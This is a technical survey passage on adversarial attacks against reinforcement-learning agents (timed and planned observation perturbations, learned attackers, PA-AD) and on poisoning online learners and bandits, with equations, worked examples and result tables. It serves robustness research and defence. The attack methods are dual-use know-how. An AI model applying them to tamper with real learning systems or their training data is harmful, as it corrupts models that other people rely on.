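Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, study an attacker who may alter only $\Gamma$ of the $L$ frames in an episode, perhaps to avoid detection. Let $b_t$ be 1 if the attacker alters frame $t$ and 0 if not, and let $\delta_t$ be the change. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_{b,\,\delta}\; R(s_1 + b_1\delta_1, \ldots, s_L + b_L\delta_L) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_t b_t \le \Gamma,$$

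where $R$ is the expected return. An episode of 100 frames allows $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, choices of which frames to alter, and the later frames themselves depend on the earlier choices.

Lin and colleagues replaced this problem with a simple rule. The attacker measures how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst,

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s),$$

and alters the frame only if $c(s)$ reaches a threshold. In Pong the preference is weak when the ball is far away and strong when it is about to reach the paddle. The attacker then pushes the agent towards its least preferred action.

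The experiments used five Atari games (Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command) and agents trained with two algorithms. On average, altering 25 percent of the frames reduced the return as much as altering all of them. The attacker could choose these frames without predicting the future, because the agent's own preferences already indicated which moments mattered. However, an attack on every frame isn't necessarily the most damaging one possible, so matching it doesn't show that the timing was optimal. A more recent timed attack, *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models the perturbations as a sequence and concentrates them where an action's advantage is high, meaning that its long-run value is well above the average for that state.

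Luring the agent to a chosen state does require prediction. Lin and colleagues trained a video model to predict the frame that would follow a given sequence of actions. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. It samples 2,000 sequences of actions, keeps the 400 whose predicted final frames are closest to the target, and samples again from a distribution fitted to those.
2. It takes the best sequence it has found and perturbs the current frame so that the agent chooses the first action in that sequence.
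3. The agent acts, and the game moves to a new state.
4. The attacker makes a new plan from there, in case the agent did not do as intended.

The attack reached targets up to 40 steps away more than 70 percent of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video model's predictions were less accurate. An attacker who knows everything about the agent can still fail by not knowing enough about the game. The test was also fairly lenient. Lin and colleagues generated each target by playing random actions from the starting point, so every target was reachable and none was especially harmful to the agent. The experiment shows that an attacker can steer an agent for a while, but steering it into a rare disaster could be much harder.

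### The attacker's own decision problem

Neither tactic finds the attack that lowers the return most. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, show that finding this attack means solving a Markov decision process. When the environment is in state $s$, the attacker shows the agent a false state $\hat s$ from a permitted set $B(s)$, for example all sensor readings within $\epsilon$ of the true ones. The agent chooses its action based on $\hat s$, but the next state depends on that action and the true state $s$.

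The attacker's MDP has the same states as the agent's, and its actions are the false states in $B(s)$. Its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Its transition probabilities combine the agent's policy with the environment:

$$\hat p(s' \mid s, \hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, p(s' \mid s, a).$$

Let $V(s)$ be the agent's value under the worst attack. It satisfies the Bellman equation

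$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

The $V(s')$ on the right is the value of the next state when the attacker continues to attack from there. To see why this matters, change the example so that the 10 no longer arrives automatically. After B, the agent has to press a button to collect it, and pressing the wrong button pays −5. Assume the attacker can make the agent take either action at each step. At the second step the attacker can bring about −5, so at the first step the equation gives

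$$V = \min\{1,\; 0 + 0.9 \times (-5)\} = -4.5.$$

The best attack leaves the first observation unchanged so that the agent chooses B, then alters what the agent observes when it chooses a button. The table compares this attack with simpler rules for attacking a well-trained agent, which prefers B and then the right button.

| Attacker's rule | Return if the 10 is automatic | Return if the agent must press a button |
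|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9 | 9 |
| Minimize the immediate reward | 9 | −4.5 |
| Discourage the favourite action | 1 | 1 |
| Choose the action with the agent's lowest Q-value | 1 | 1 |
| Solve the Bellman equation | 1 | −4.5 |

The agent's Q-values mislead the attacker in the second version because they don't account for later interference. They give B a value of 9, but it is worth −4.5 to an agent under continued attack. Minimizing the immediate reward happens to work in this version, but it has no effect in the first.

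Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar point with a small grid. The agent has to pass through one cell and move right from it to reach either a reward of +1 or a penalty of −1. An attack that always discourages the agent's preferred action makes it less likely to go through, and so less likely to reach the penalty as well as the reward.

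With finitely many states and permitted observations, an optimal attack always exists, and it need not be random. If two guesses at the table of values $V$ differ by at most $d$, applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to both leaves them at most $\gamma d$ apart, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. If an attacker chooses at random between several false observations in some state, the resulting value is a weighted average of the values of those observations, which can't be lower than the lowest of them. The attacker therefore does at least as well by always showing the observation with the lowest value. Doing this in every state gives one deterministic attack that is optimal from every starting state.

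The defender has no such guarantee, because in some environments no policy is the best defence from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states, in which the attacker can make any state look like any other. The policy that is best without an attack has a value of 100 from every state, but the attacker reduces this to 0. Flipping a coin to choose each action has a value of 50 from every state, with or without an attack, because it ignores what the agent sees. Under attack, always taking the first action has a value of 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third.

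The attacker's MDP has this simple form only if the agent's policy is fixed and depends on the current observation alone. If the agent has a memory, the attack state should include it. An experiment in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) shows this with an agent that moves around a five-by-five grid, keeps a list of the cells it could be in, and picks the action with the best worst-case value over that list. Its average return was −159 against attackers that saw only its true position, and −435 against attackers that could also see the list. The agent did even worse without an attack, averaging −687, because it was so cautious that it usually ran out of time before reaching its goal.

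### Training a second agent to attack

Solving the Bellman equation exactly requires known transition probabilities and a manageable number of states. For larger problems, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains an attacking agent by ordinary reinforcement learning. The attacker's neural network takes the true state as input and outputs a change, which the algorithm clips to the permitted size. The victim acts on the altered observation, and the attacker receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed. After many steps, a standard training algorithm updates the network, and the process repeats.

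This attacker needs to see true states and rewards and to run the victim long enough to learn from the results, which is much more demanding than computing one gradient per frame. It doesn't need the victim's gradients or the environment's transition probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that earn most of their reward by moving forward. They compared it with two attacks from their 2020 paper:

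- *Maximal action difference* looks for the observation that changes the victim's action most, without asking what the new action will lead to.
- *Robust Sarsa* first learns a Q-function from the victim's normal behaviour, then looks at each step for the observation that produces the lowest-valued action.

Robust Sarsa was the strongest earlier attack. It made Ant, a four-legged robot, stop moving, which cut its return from 5,687 to 268. The learned attacker made Ant walk backwards, which lowered its return to −872. HalfCheetah, a running robot, had a small positive return under robust Sarsa and a negative one under the learned attacker.

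This kind of failure can occur without a neural network. In a small grid world, Zhang and colleagues computed an optimal policy exactly and stored it in a table. An attacker who could shift the agent's apparent position by one cell made it walk into a trap repeatedly.

### Planning over actions instead of pixels

The learned attacker is hard to train on images. A typical preprocessed Atari frame has $84 \times 84 = 7{,}056$ pixels, and the attacker has to learn by trial and error how to change all of them. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) makes this problem smaller with a method called PA-AD. If two perturbations lead the victim to choose the same action, they have the same consequences, because the next state depends on the true state and the action. The attacker can therefore plan over actions first and then work out the pixel changes. Atari games have at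 most 18 actions.

PA-AD splits the attack between a "director" and an "actor". The director is a reinforcement learner that sees the true state and chooses which action the victim should take. The actor uses the victim's gradients to look for a permitted perturbation that produces this action. This step is a one-shot attack like those on classifiers. If the victim samples its actions from a distribution, the director instead chooses a direction in which to shift the probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far in that direction as it can. If the actor solves its part exactly, the best director gives the best possible attack. In practice, the actor's solution is approximate, and the actor needs white-box access to the victim.

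The difference is large on images. A DQN agent normally wins Pong by 21 points. With changes limited to 0.0002 per pixel, an attack that discouraged the agent's favourite action made it lose by 10, and PA-AD made it lose by 21, the worst possible score. Zhang and colleagues' learned attacker, trained for as many steps as PA-AD, left it winning by 20. In RoadRunner, with a limit of 0.0005, the normal score of 46,278 fell to 17,012 when the attack discouraged the favourite action, to 0 under PA-AD, and only to 43,615 under Zhang and colleagues' attacker.

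The two learned attacks had closer results on the simulated robots, which have 11 to 111 sensor readings instead of thousands of pixels. The table shows average returns, where $\epsilon$ is the largest permitted change to any normalized reading.

| Robot | $\epsilon$ | No attack | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
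| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Attacks that account for more of the future generally do more damage. Maximal action difference ignores later consequences, while robust Sarsa includes them but assumes later observations will be accurate. The two learned attacks also account for their own later interference. On Walker2d, though, the gap between robust Sarsa and the learned attacker is smaller than the variation between episodes. Much of the damage on every robot comes from attacks that do no planning.

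Qiaoben and colleagues planned attacks another way. Their attacker first trains a separate agent to get the lowest return it can, without involving the victim. During the attack, it uses PGD to alter each observation so that the victim imitates this agent. On Atari, training the agent took 1 million steps, compared with 10 million for the DQN victims. In Qbert, a DQN victim that normally scored about 9,400 scored 14 under this attack and 158 under a PGD attack that used the victim's own Q-values. The method needs a perturbation budget large enough to make the victim follow the agent closely. In Space Invaders, against victims trained with a different algorithm, it was no better than an attack that changed the victim's action distribution as much as possible.

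### When attacking each frame is enough

Planning makes little difference if the simpler attack already does as much harm as possible. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinary DQN agent by applying ten steps of PGD to each frame, changing each pixel by at most $1/255$, or one brightness level. The agent's scores fell to the lowest possible in both Pong, where it went from winning by 21 points to losing by 21, and Freeway, a game about crossing a road, where it went from 34 to 0.

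The limit of 0.0002 in the PA-AD experiment on Pong is about a twentieth of this. The agents were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the main benefit of planning in Pong is that smaller perturbations are enough. An attacker allowed larger perturbations can treat the game as a series of separate images and still win. Pong probably suits this approach because the agent loses a point as soon as it misses the ball, and there are few ways for a bad move to help the attacker later.

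### What this means for measuring robustness

An attack gives only a lower bound on how far an agent's return can fall, because a stronger attack might reduce it further. A low score under a per-frame attack is therefore good evidence that the agent is vulnerable, but a high score is poor evidence that it is robust.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proposed a training method that penalizes an agent if small changes in its observations can cause large changes in its actions. An agent trained this way to control the Ant robot had a normal return of 4,292 and a return of 4,662 under maximal action difference, so it appeared completely robust by that test. But the learned attacker reduced its return to 2,511, and PA-AD reduced it to −1,296. Maximal action difference searches for the same changes in action that the training penalizes, so it was likely to miss any remaining weaknesses.

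Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. Their ordinary Ant agent had a return of 5,381, which fell to 1,768 under maximal action difference and to −3,107 under PA-AD. On Hopper, however, another learned attack, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, reduced the return to 79, compared with 823 under PA-AD. Measuring robustness therefore requires trying several attacks and reporting the lowest return.

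Li and colleagues also trained agents against the strongest attacks they could find. Their Ant agent's average return never fell below 1,648 under any attack in the comparison, but its return without an attack was only 1,709, about a third of the ordinary agent's. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that strong attacks are hard to train against partly because perturbations compound over an episode. If the attack is too strong, the task can become impossible and the agent has nothing to learn from.

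An attack that looks only one step ahead can still work if it judges that step by its long-run consequences. Venkatesh and colleagues tested a standard agent in a continuous version of their grid world, where its normal return was 4.08. Ten steps of PGD against the action it would normally take left the return at 4.06, which made the agent look very robust. A learned attacker reduced the return to −18.12. A third attack tried 32 altered observations at each step and kept the one whose resulting action had the lowest long-run value in the true state. It reduced the return to −20.75, about as low as the learned attacker's result given the variation between training runs. The third attack required no attacker training, so PGD failed here because of its objective, not because it didn't plan over many steps.

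Tests with learned attackers can also give a misleading picture of an agent's robustness. Venkatesh and colleagues trained three attackers in the same way against the standard agent on their five-by-five grid, and tested each on 500 versions of the agent. The three average returns had a standard deviation of 158 around a mean of −612. When they took the worst result for each version from a pool of 21 learned attackers and a test with no attack, the average was −969. In a separate pole-balancing test, some attackers never made the pole fall during training. They had no failures to learn from, so the agent's perfect score against them was not evidence of its robustness.

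The same problem affects agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, such as DreamerV3. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *WMAttack* that weak, manually tuned attacks make such agents look more robust than they are. Their system searches over several kinds of image attack and their settings, using the returns from complete runs to decide what to try next. On 26 Atari games, the attacks it found caused a normalized reward loss of 1.034, compared with 0.497 for a baseline search. On 20 control tasks, the losses were 0.682 and 0.319. The search can also change the size of the perturbation, so these figures don't compare attacks of equal strength, but they do show how much a robustness score can depend on the effort put into finding the attack.

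## Poisoning a model that learns from a stream of independent data

Unlike a trained game-playing agent, a program that learns to read postcodes changes its parameters after every envelope, but its predictions don't affect which envelope arrives next, so its clean data stay iid. If an attacker falsifies the label on one envelope, every later update starts from different parameters than it would have otherwise.

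*Adversarial Learning in Sequential Decisionmaking* (Zhang, 2021) contrasts poisoning a stored dataset, which is a bilevel problem, with poisoning a stream, which is an optimal control problem. Optimal control studies how to steer a system, such as a rocket, through a series of decisions with the lowest total penalty. When poisoning a stream, the attacker steers the victim's parameters by altering training items.

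### The attack as a control problem

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, write the problem as an MDP in which the attacker is the agent. At step $t$ the victim has parameters $\theta_t$, and a clean item $z_t$ arrives from a fixed distribution $P$. The attacker replaces it with $a_t$, and the victim updates its parameters by a known rule:

$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, a_t).$$

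The attack state is the pair $(\theta_t, z_t)$, and the action is the altered item $a_t$. The next parameters follow from $f$ with certainty. The next clean item is a fresh draw from $P$, whatever the attacker has done. Each step has a running cost,

$$g(\theta_t, z_t, a_t) = \lambda\, g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{per}}(z_t, a_t),$$

where $g_{\text{nef}}$ measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, $g_{\text{per}}$ measures the change to the item, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The attacker looks for a rule $\phi$ for choosing $a_t$ from the attack state that minimizes the discounted total

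$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t g(\theta_t, z_t, a_t).$$

This attacker has white-box access to the learner, including its update rule and current parameters, but doesn't know $P$ or any future item.

An altered item can affect $\theta_{t+1}$ but not $\theta_t$. The general formula defines the current cost using $\theta_t$, so an attacker who considered only that cost would leave every item unchanged. The clustering experiment by Zhang, Zhu and Lessard instead computes the cost from the updated parameters, as does the example below.

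### A learner with one parameter

Suppose a learner keeps a single number $w$ and moves it 10 percent of the way towards each item it receives:

$$w_{t+1} = 0.9\,w_t + 0.1\,a_t.$$

Every clean item is 0, and the attacker wants $w$ to be 1. The cost of a step is

$$10\,(w_{t+1} - 1)^2 + a_t^2.$$

Without an attack, $w$ stays at 0 and each step costs 10.

A greedy attacker minimizes this cost one step at a time. Setting the derivative with respect to $a_t$ to zero gives $a_t = 1 - w_{t+1}$. Once $w$ stops changing, it equals the item the model keeps receiving, so $w = 1 - w$ and both equal 0.5. The cost per step is then $2.5 + 0.25 = 2.75$.

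Holding $w$ steady has a cost of $10(w-1)^2 + w^2$ per step, which is smallest at $w = 10/11 \approx 0.909$. The cost there is also about 0.909, about a third of the greedy attacker's. The greedy attacker settles at a lower $w$ because it counts all of the perturbation cost but only a tenth of the benefit. Raising one item by $\delta$ leaves $w$ higher by $0.1\delta$ after the first update and by a shrinking amount after each later one. These amounts add up to $\delta$, but the greedy calculation includes only the first.

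The planned attack, which gets from 0 to 0.909 at the lowest total undiscounted cost, begins with an item of 2.67, while the greedy attack begins with 0.91. The planned attack's first step has a cost of 12.5, more than the cost of doing nothing, compared with 9.1 for the greedy attack. By the fourth step, the planned attack has the lower total cost so far.

An attacker can also plan a limited number of steps ahead, make the first change in that plan, and then plan again. The table shows the results for different attack horizons.

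| Attack horizon | Where $w$ settles | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (greedy) | 0.500 | 2.750 |
| 2 steps | 0.664 | 1.567 |
| 5 steps | 0.833 | 0.973 |
| 10 steps | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Unlimited | 0.909 | 0.909 |

Planning ten steps ahead is almost enough because the learner largely forgets an item within a few dozen updates, and most of the item's effect comes early. If the learner moved only 1 percent of the way to each item, the attacker would have to plan about ten times as far ahead. Planning an attack on a slow learner therefore takes more computation.

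### Planning without knowing the future

The attacker in this example knew that every clean item would be 0. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard handle an unknown stream with model predictive control, which engineers use to run cars and chemical plants. The attacker records the clean items seen so far and draws $h$ of them at random to stand in for the next $h$ items. A standard solver then finds the $h$ altered items with the lowest total cost. The attacker submits only the first, observes the real item that arrives next, discards the rest of the plan and starts again. Frequent replanning keeps the attacker from following a plan based on a bad guess. The attacker could average over several imagined streams, but one was enough in their experiments.

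This takes a lot of computation for every item. The other method does most of its computation before the attack. The attacker uses 1,000 clean items collected in advance to simulate the victim and train an attack policy by reinforcement learning. One neural network takes the victim's parameters and the incoming item and outputs an altered item. A second network estimates the long-run cost of that choice, and the attacker uses its gradient to improve the first. During the attack, the policy stays fixed, and choosing an altered item takes a single pass through the first network.

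The learned policy works as a black-box attack only in a limited sense. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard call it suitable for black-box attacks because training it doesn't require the formula for $f$. But the attacker must still see the victim's parameters, since the network's input includes $\theta_t$, and must have some way of running the victim or a copy of it many times.

### Greedy and planned attacks in experiments

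The clustering experiment used a learner that keeps two centres on a line and moves both towards each new item, the nearer one more strongly. Half the data came from a normal distribution with mean −1 and half from one with mean +1. The centres started at −2 and +2. Clean data would draw them inwards, but the attacker wanted to move them out to −3 and +3. The learning rate was 0.01, and the planner's horizon was 100 steps. The table shows the discounted cost over 500 items.

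| Attack | Cumulative cost |
|---|---|
| None | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Learned policy | 1,267 |
| Model predictive control | 1,265 |
| Planned with the future stream known | 1,256 |

The greedy attack altered each item slightly and failed to hold the centres back. Both planning methods made large changes early on, drove the centres to their targets, and then needed only small changes to keep them there. Knowing every future item lowered the cost by only 9 more. This makes sense for an iid stream and a slow learner. Each item has little effect on its own, so the attacker only needs to know what items are like on average, which it can estimate from past data.

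Zhang, Zhu and Lessard repeated the comparison on ten real datasets, five with the clustering learner and five with online logistic regression, a simple classifier. The datasets included banknotes, breast cancer records and handwritten digits. The initial parameters and the attacker's targets were random, and each run lasted 300 items. On all ten datasets, the greedy attack did only slightly better than no attack.

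The planner's results depended on its horizon, the number of steps ahead it planned. The researchers allowed it 24 hours per run, the time needed to train the learned policy, or about five minutes per item. In seven tasks this was enough for a horizon of 80, and the planner matched an attacker who knew the future. In the other three, all logistic regression, its horizon was only 20. There it did worse than the learned policy and behaved like a mixture of the greedy and optimal attacks. It failed to make the early changes that raise running costs at first but lower them later. In several of the logistic regression tasks, the successful attacks' running costs rose above those of the greedy attack and of no attack during the first 50 or so items, then fell much faster.

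The models in these experiments were small, with at most 30 features after preprocessing, and the attacker could alter every item. Planning gave a large benefit under those conditions, but the computation became a burden even on problems this small.

A greedy attack can be slow even when there is no penalty for changing the data. Zhang considers an attacker who supplies all of a regression learner's data, within limits on the size of each item, and wants to reach a target model in as few updates as possible. From three starting points, the greedy attack needed 219, 241 and 310 updates, while planned attacks needed 151, 153 and 259. The greedy attack made fast progress at first and then slowed down. A simple rule that moved the model in a straight line needed 172, 166 and 305, so it achieved some of the benefit of planning without solving the full control problem.

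### An attacker who knows the whole stream

In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) assume that the attacker knows every item in the stream and its order in advance, and can alter up to $K$ of the $T$ items. In their semi-online setting, the attacker cares only about the final model, as when a company trains a spam filter on a stream of emails and then stops updating it. In their fully online setting, the attacker wants to do damage throughout the stream, for example to a program that predicts share prices while it learns.

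Nothing is uncertain for this attacker, but the zero-gradient equation used against stored datasets no longer works. A model that has made one pass through a stream need not be at the minimum of any training objective. The attacker has to follow the effect of item $x_i$ through each later update. If the matrix $J_t$ holds the derivatives of $w_{t+1}$ with respect to $w_t$, the effect on the final model is

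$$\frac{\partial w_T}{\partial x_i} = J_{T-1}\,J_{T-2} \cdots J_{i+1}\,\frac{\partial w_{i+1}}{\partial x_i}.$$

The attacker can reuse most of this product by working backwards from the end, so computing the gradients for all the items takes time proportional to $Td^2$ for a model with $d$ parameters.

The attacker must also choose which items to alter. Wang and Chaudhuri used streams of 400 items in their experiments, and there are more than $10^{55}$ ways to pick 40 of them. They tried three ways to narrow the search. The incremental attack keeps adjusting whichever item has the largest gradient. The interval attack tries blocks of consecutive items. The teach-and-reinforce attack alters a block at the start and then evenly spaced items through the rest of the stream.

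They tested these attacks on linear classifiers for digits, clothing, spam and artificial data. When only the final model mattered, the incremental and interval attacks generally did the most damage. If the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, these attacks altered items near the end of the stream, because later data had little time to erase the effects. When the whole run mattered, the same attacks altered items mostly near the beginning or spread their changes out, and teach-and-reinforce was the most damaging overall.

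When the learning rate fell quickly, in proportion to $1/t$, the incremental and interval attacks concentrated on the start of the stream for both goals. The hundredth item could move the model only a hundredth as far as the first. Learners with this rate were also the most vulnerable, probably because their final parameters depended heavily on a few early items.

The best online attacks did more damage than flipping labels, and more than an attack designed for a stored dataset, which inserted points generated by Biggio and colleagues' method at random positions in the stream. The comparison shows that knowing the order of the data is useful, but it doesn't show the value of reacting to the victim, because an attacker who knows the stream and the update rule can calculate every change before training starts.

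### When a greedy attack comes close to optimal

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about greedy attacks. They study a "student" model that learns from labels supplied by a "teacher", while an attacker moves each label some fraction $a$ of the way towards the answer of a target model. The attacker pays for the student's squared error relative to the target and for $a^2$, with a parameter $C$ setting the price of altering labels. For a linear student that learns from very large batches, the best attack eventually moves it a fraction

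$$\frac{1}{C+1}$$

of the way from the teacher to the target. In the one-parameter example above, the squared perturbation has a tenth of the weight of the squared distance from the target, so $C = 0.1$ and the formula gives 0.909.

Their greedy attacker also reaches this level, because the calculation gives the next step extra weight. The right weight is roughly the number of updates over which the learner forgets, or one divided by the share of the distance it moves at each update. In the one-parameter example this is $1/0.1 = 10$. The attacker then minimizes

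$$10 \times 10\,(w_{t+1} - 1)^2 + a_t^2$$

at each step, and $w$ settles at 0.909 instead of 0.5. The weight stands in for all the later benefits that an ordinary greedy attack ignores.

The weighted attack still reaches that level wastefully. It begins with an item of 5, and its first step incurs a loss of 27.5, compared with 12.5 for the best plan. Its total loss on the way to that level is about 8.7 higher than the best plan's, but this excess occurs only once, while the unweighted attack goes on losing 1.84 at every step.

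In simulations with a linear model and a simple nonlinear one, the weighted greedy attack performed almost as well in the long run as an attacker who knew the future stream, and better than one trained by reinforcement learning. Margiotta and colleagues measured performance over the last 1,000 of 100,000 batches, which excludes any early inefficiency. Finding the best attack on a known stream was infeasible for a two-layer neural network, so this comparison is not available for larger models.

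The results therefore don't contradict those of Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, whose greedy attack gives the next step no extra weight. An attacker can replace planning at every step with one well-chosen number if the learner forgets at a steady rate and only its long-run behaviour matters. To choose that number, the attacker must still know the learning rate or simulate the victim beforehand.

Small batches make the greedy attack stronger. With $C = 1$, it moves the linear student 50 percent of the way to the target when batches are very large, about 55 percent when they contain ten items, and 75 percent when items arrive one at a time. An attacker who sees one item at a time can push hardest on the items that will move the student most. If the attacker can perturb each item in a batch separately, the attack moves the student 75 percent of the way at any batch size.

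Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to plan ahead. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector that keeps an average of past network traffic and rejects anything further than a distance $r$ from it. The attacker wants it to accept a particular malicious request that is too far away. A greedy attacker sends a point on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of that request, waits for the average to move, and repeats. If the detector gives all its data equal weight, this attack is optimal over the whole sequence, because each point moves the average as far as possible, a large step now doesn't reduce the size of later steps, and there is no penalty for sending false points far from normal traffic.

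An attack can be easy to plan and still require a great deal of data. If the detector starts with $n$ points and remembers everything, moving its average by $D$ times the radius $r$ takes at least

$$n\,(e^{D} - 1)$$

false points. With $n = 100$ and $D = 5$, that is about 14,700. If each new point instead replaces an average old one, so that the memory stays at 100 points, the number is only $nD = 500$. The second detector adapts better to real changes in traffic, which is usually the reason to keep learning online, but the same property makes it much easier to poison. Both figures assume that the attacker sends all the traffic during the attack. Genuine traffic would pull the average back.

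### What the attacker gains by watching

This pull from genuine data supports the view in the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) that continually updated models resist traditional poisoning better than models trained on a fixed dataset. If the attacker of the one-parameter learner stops at 0.909, the next 22 clean items remove 90 percent of the attack's effect. A poisoned archive, by contrast, goes on affecting every model trained on it.

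However, an attacker with access to the stream can observe the victim and correct the attack as it proceeds. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard argue that this makes online poisoning potentially more dangerous than poisoning a fixed dataset. Online access cannot make the best attack worse, because the attacker can always ignore what they see and follow a plan made in advance.

The one-parameter example shows how much an attacker might gain by watching. The clean items now vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the perturbation cost is the squared difference between the clean and altered items. The table gives the long-run average cost per step for different attackers.

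| Attacker | Cost per step |
|---|---|
| No attack | 10.53 |
| Greedy, sees $w$ and the current item | 3.03 |
| Adds 0.909 to every item without looking | 1.44 |
| Plans ahead, sees $w$ and the current item | 1.12 |
| Plans ahead, also knows all future items | 1.07 |

Watching the victim lowers the planner's cost from 1.44 to 1.12 because the attacker can cancel some of the random movement in $w$. Knowing the future as well lowers it by only about another 0.05. But an attacker who chooses a good constant change and never looks at the victim does much better than a greedy one who sees everything. In this example, accounting for lasting effects helps more than reacting to the latest ones. Watching would help more if the attacker were unsure how the victim learned, or if the victim chose its own data.

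Experiments on larger models also suggest that online access can be powerful. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that one greedily poisoned batch cut an image classifier's accuracy from 83.38 to 72.07 percent. After a planned series of poisoned batches, a single update cut it from 82.09 to 27.66 percent. There is also theoretical support from *Separating Adaptive Streaming from Oblivious Streaming* (2021), which studies algorithms that summarize a long stream of data in little memory. It proves that, for one specially constructed problem, an algorithm needs far more memory to withstand an adversary who sees its outputs than to handle a stream fixed in advance. That problem is not a learning task, so the proof shows only that seeing the outputs can help an adversary a great deal in some settings.

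Defenders can sometimes limit what even a watchful attacker achieves. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, study learners much like the one-parameter example, in which each item comes from the attacker with a fixed probability $\epsilon$. Their attacker sees the whole history and may respond to it in any way, but must choose items from a permitted set. The method bounds the attacker's average gain without finding the best attack. It assigns a score $\lambda(\theta)$ to every possible parameter value and looks for a number $c$ such that

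$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta_{t+1})] - \lambda(\theta_t) + \ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta_t) \le c$$

for every $\theta_t$ and every item the attacker might send, where $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's gain at that step. Summed over many steps, the scores cancel except at the two ends, so the average gain cannot exceed $c$ in the long run. Bose and colleagues compute such bounds for estimating a mean and for linear classifiers. They leave deep networks to future work.

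How often the attacker can interfere also matters. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) analyses models that learn from a series of datasets, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous parameters. If an attacker keeps shifting the average of a fixed share of the datasets, in some cases no penalty guarantees that the model converges to the right answer, even when all the clean datasets come from one distribution. Likewise, adding 1 to every tenth item moves the one-parameter learner's long-run average to 0.1, however slowly it learns.

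Hu and Duan prove that a defence can restore convergence if the attacker can poison only a limited number of datasets, even when each attack is very large. A sudden change in the parameters may come from a poisoned dataset or from a clean one that is correcting earlier damage. Hu and Duan's test combines two consecutive updates to cancel the influence of everything before them, so the defender can check the latest two datasets without first knowing whether the model was already corrupted.

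## Bandits, where the learner's choices decide which data it sees

A false click can change which headline a news site shows next, and so which data it collects, whereas a false label cannot change which envelope reaches the postcode reader next. Bandits are the simplest learners whose choices affect the data they see, because those choices don't change the environment. The effect on later data makes an attack harder to plan, but it often means the attacker can succeed with much less tampering.

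### What one false reward changes

Suppose the attacker adds $\delta$ to the item at step $i$ and wants a low loss $L(\theta_{T+1})$ for the learner's final parameters. Each later item $z_t$ arrives with a probability $p(z_t \mid \theta_t)$ that may depend on the learner's current parameters. Given everything up to step $i$, the expected loss is a sum over all the sequences that might follow:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_{z_{i+1},\ldots,z_T} \Big(\prod_{t=i+1}^{T} p(z_t \mid \theta_t)\Big)\, L(\theta_{T+1}).$$

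For any given sequence, $\delta$ changes both the final parameters and the probability that the sequence occurs. The product rule, together with the identity $dp = p \, d\log p$, gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{d\delta} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla L(\theta_{T+1})^\top \frac{d\theta_{T+1}}{d\delta}\Big]}_{\text{update term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta_{T+1}) \sum_{t=i+1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p(z_t \mid \theta_t)^\top \frac{d\theta_t}{d\delta}\Big]}_{\text{sampling term}}.$$

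The update term covers the same chain of parameter updates that Wang and Chaudhuri followed, and the sampling term covers the change in the probability of later data. In an iid stream, $p$ does not depend on $\theta$, so the sampling term is zero. In a bandit, $z_t$ is an arm and its reward, and only the probability of choosing the arm depends on $\theta$.

Suppose a site keeps a score $w$ for headline A and shows A with probability $w$, and otherwise shows headline B. A always earns 0.8, and each showing changes the score to $0.9w + 0.08$. Showing B leaves the score alone. The attacker wants a low final score, the score is now 0.5, and one round remains. The derivative of the expected final score with respect to the current one has two parts:

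- The update term is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.95$.
- The sampling term is $0.53 - 0.50 = 0.03$, the difference between the final scores after showing A and after showing B.

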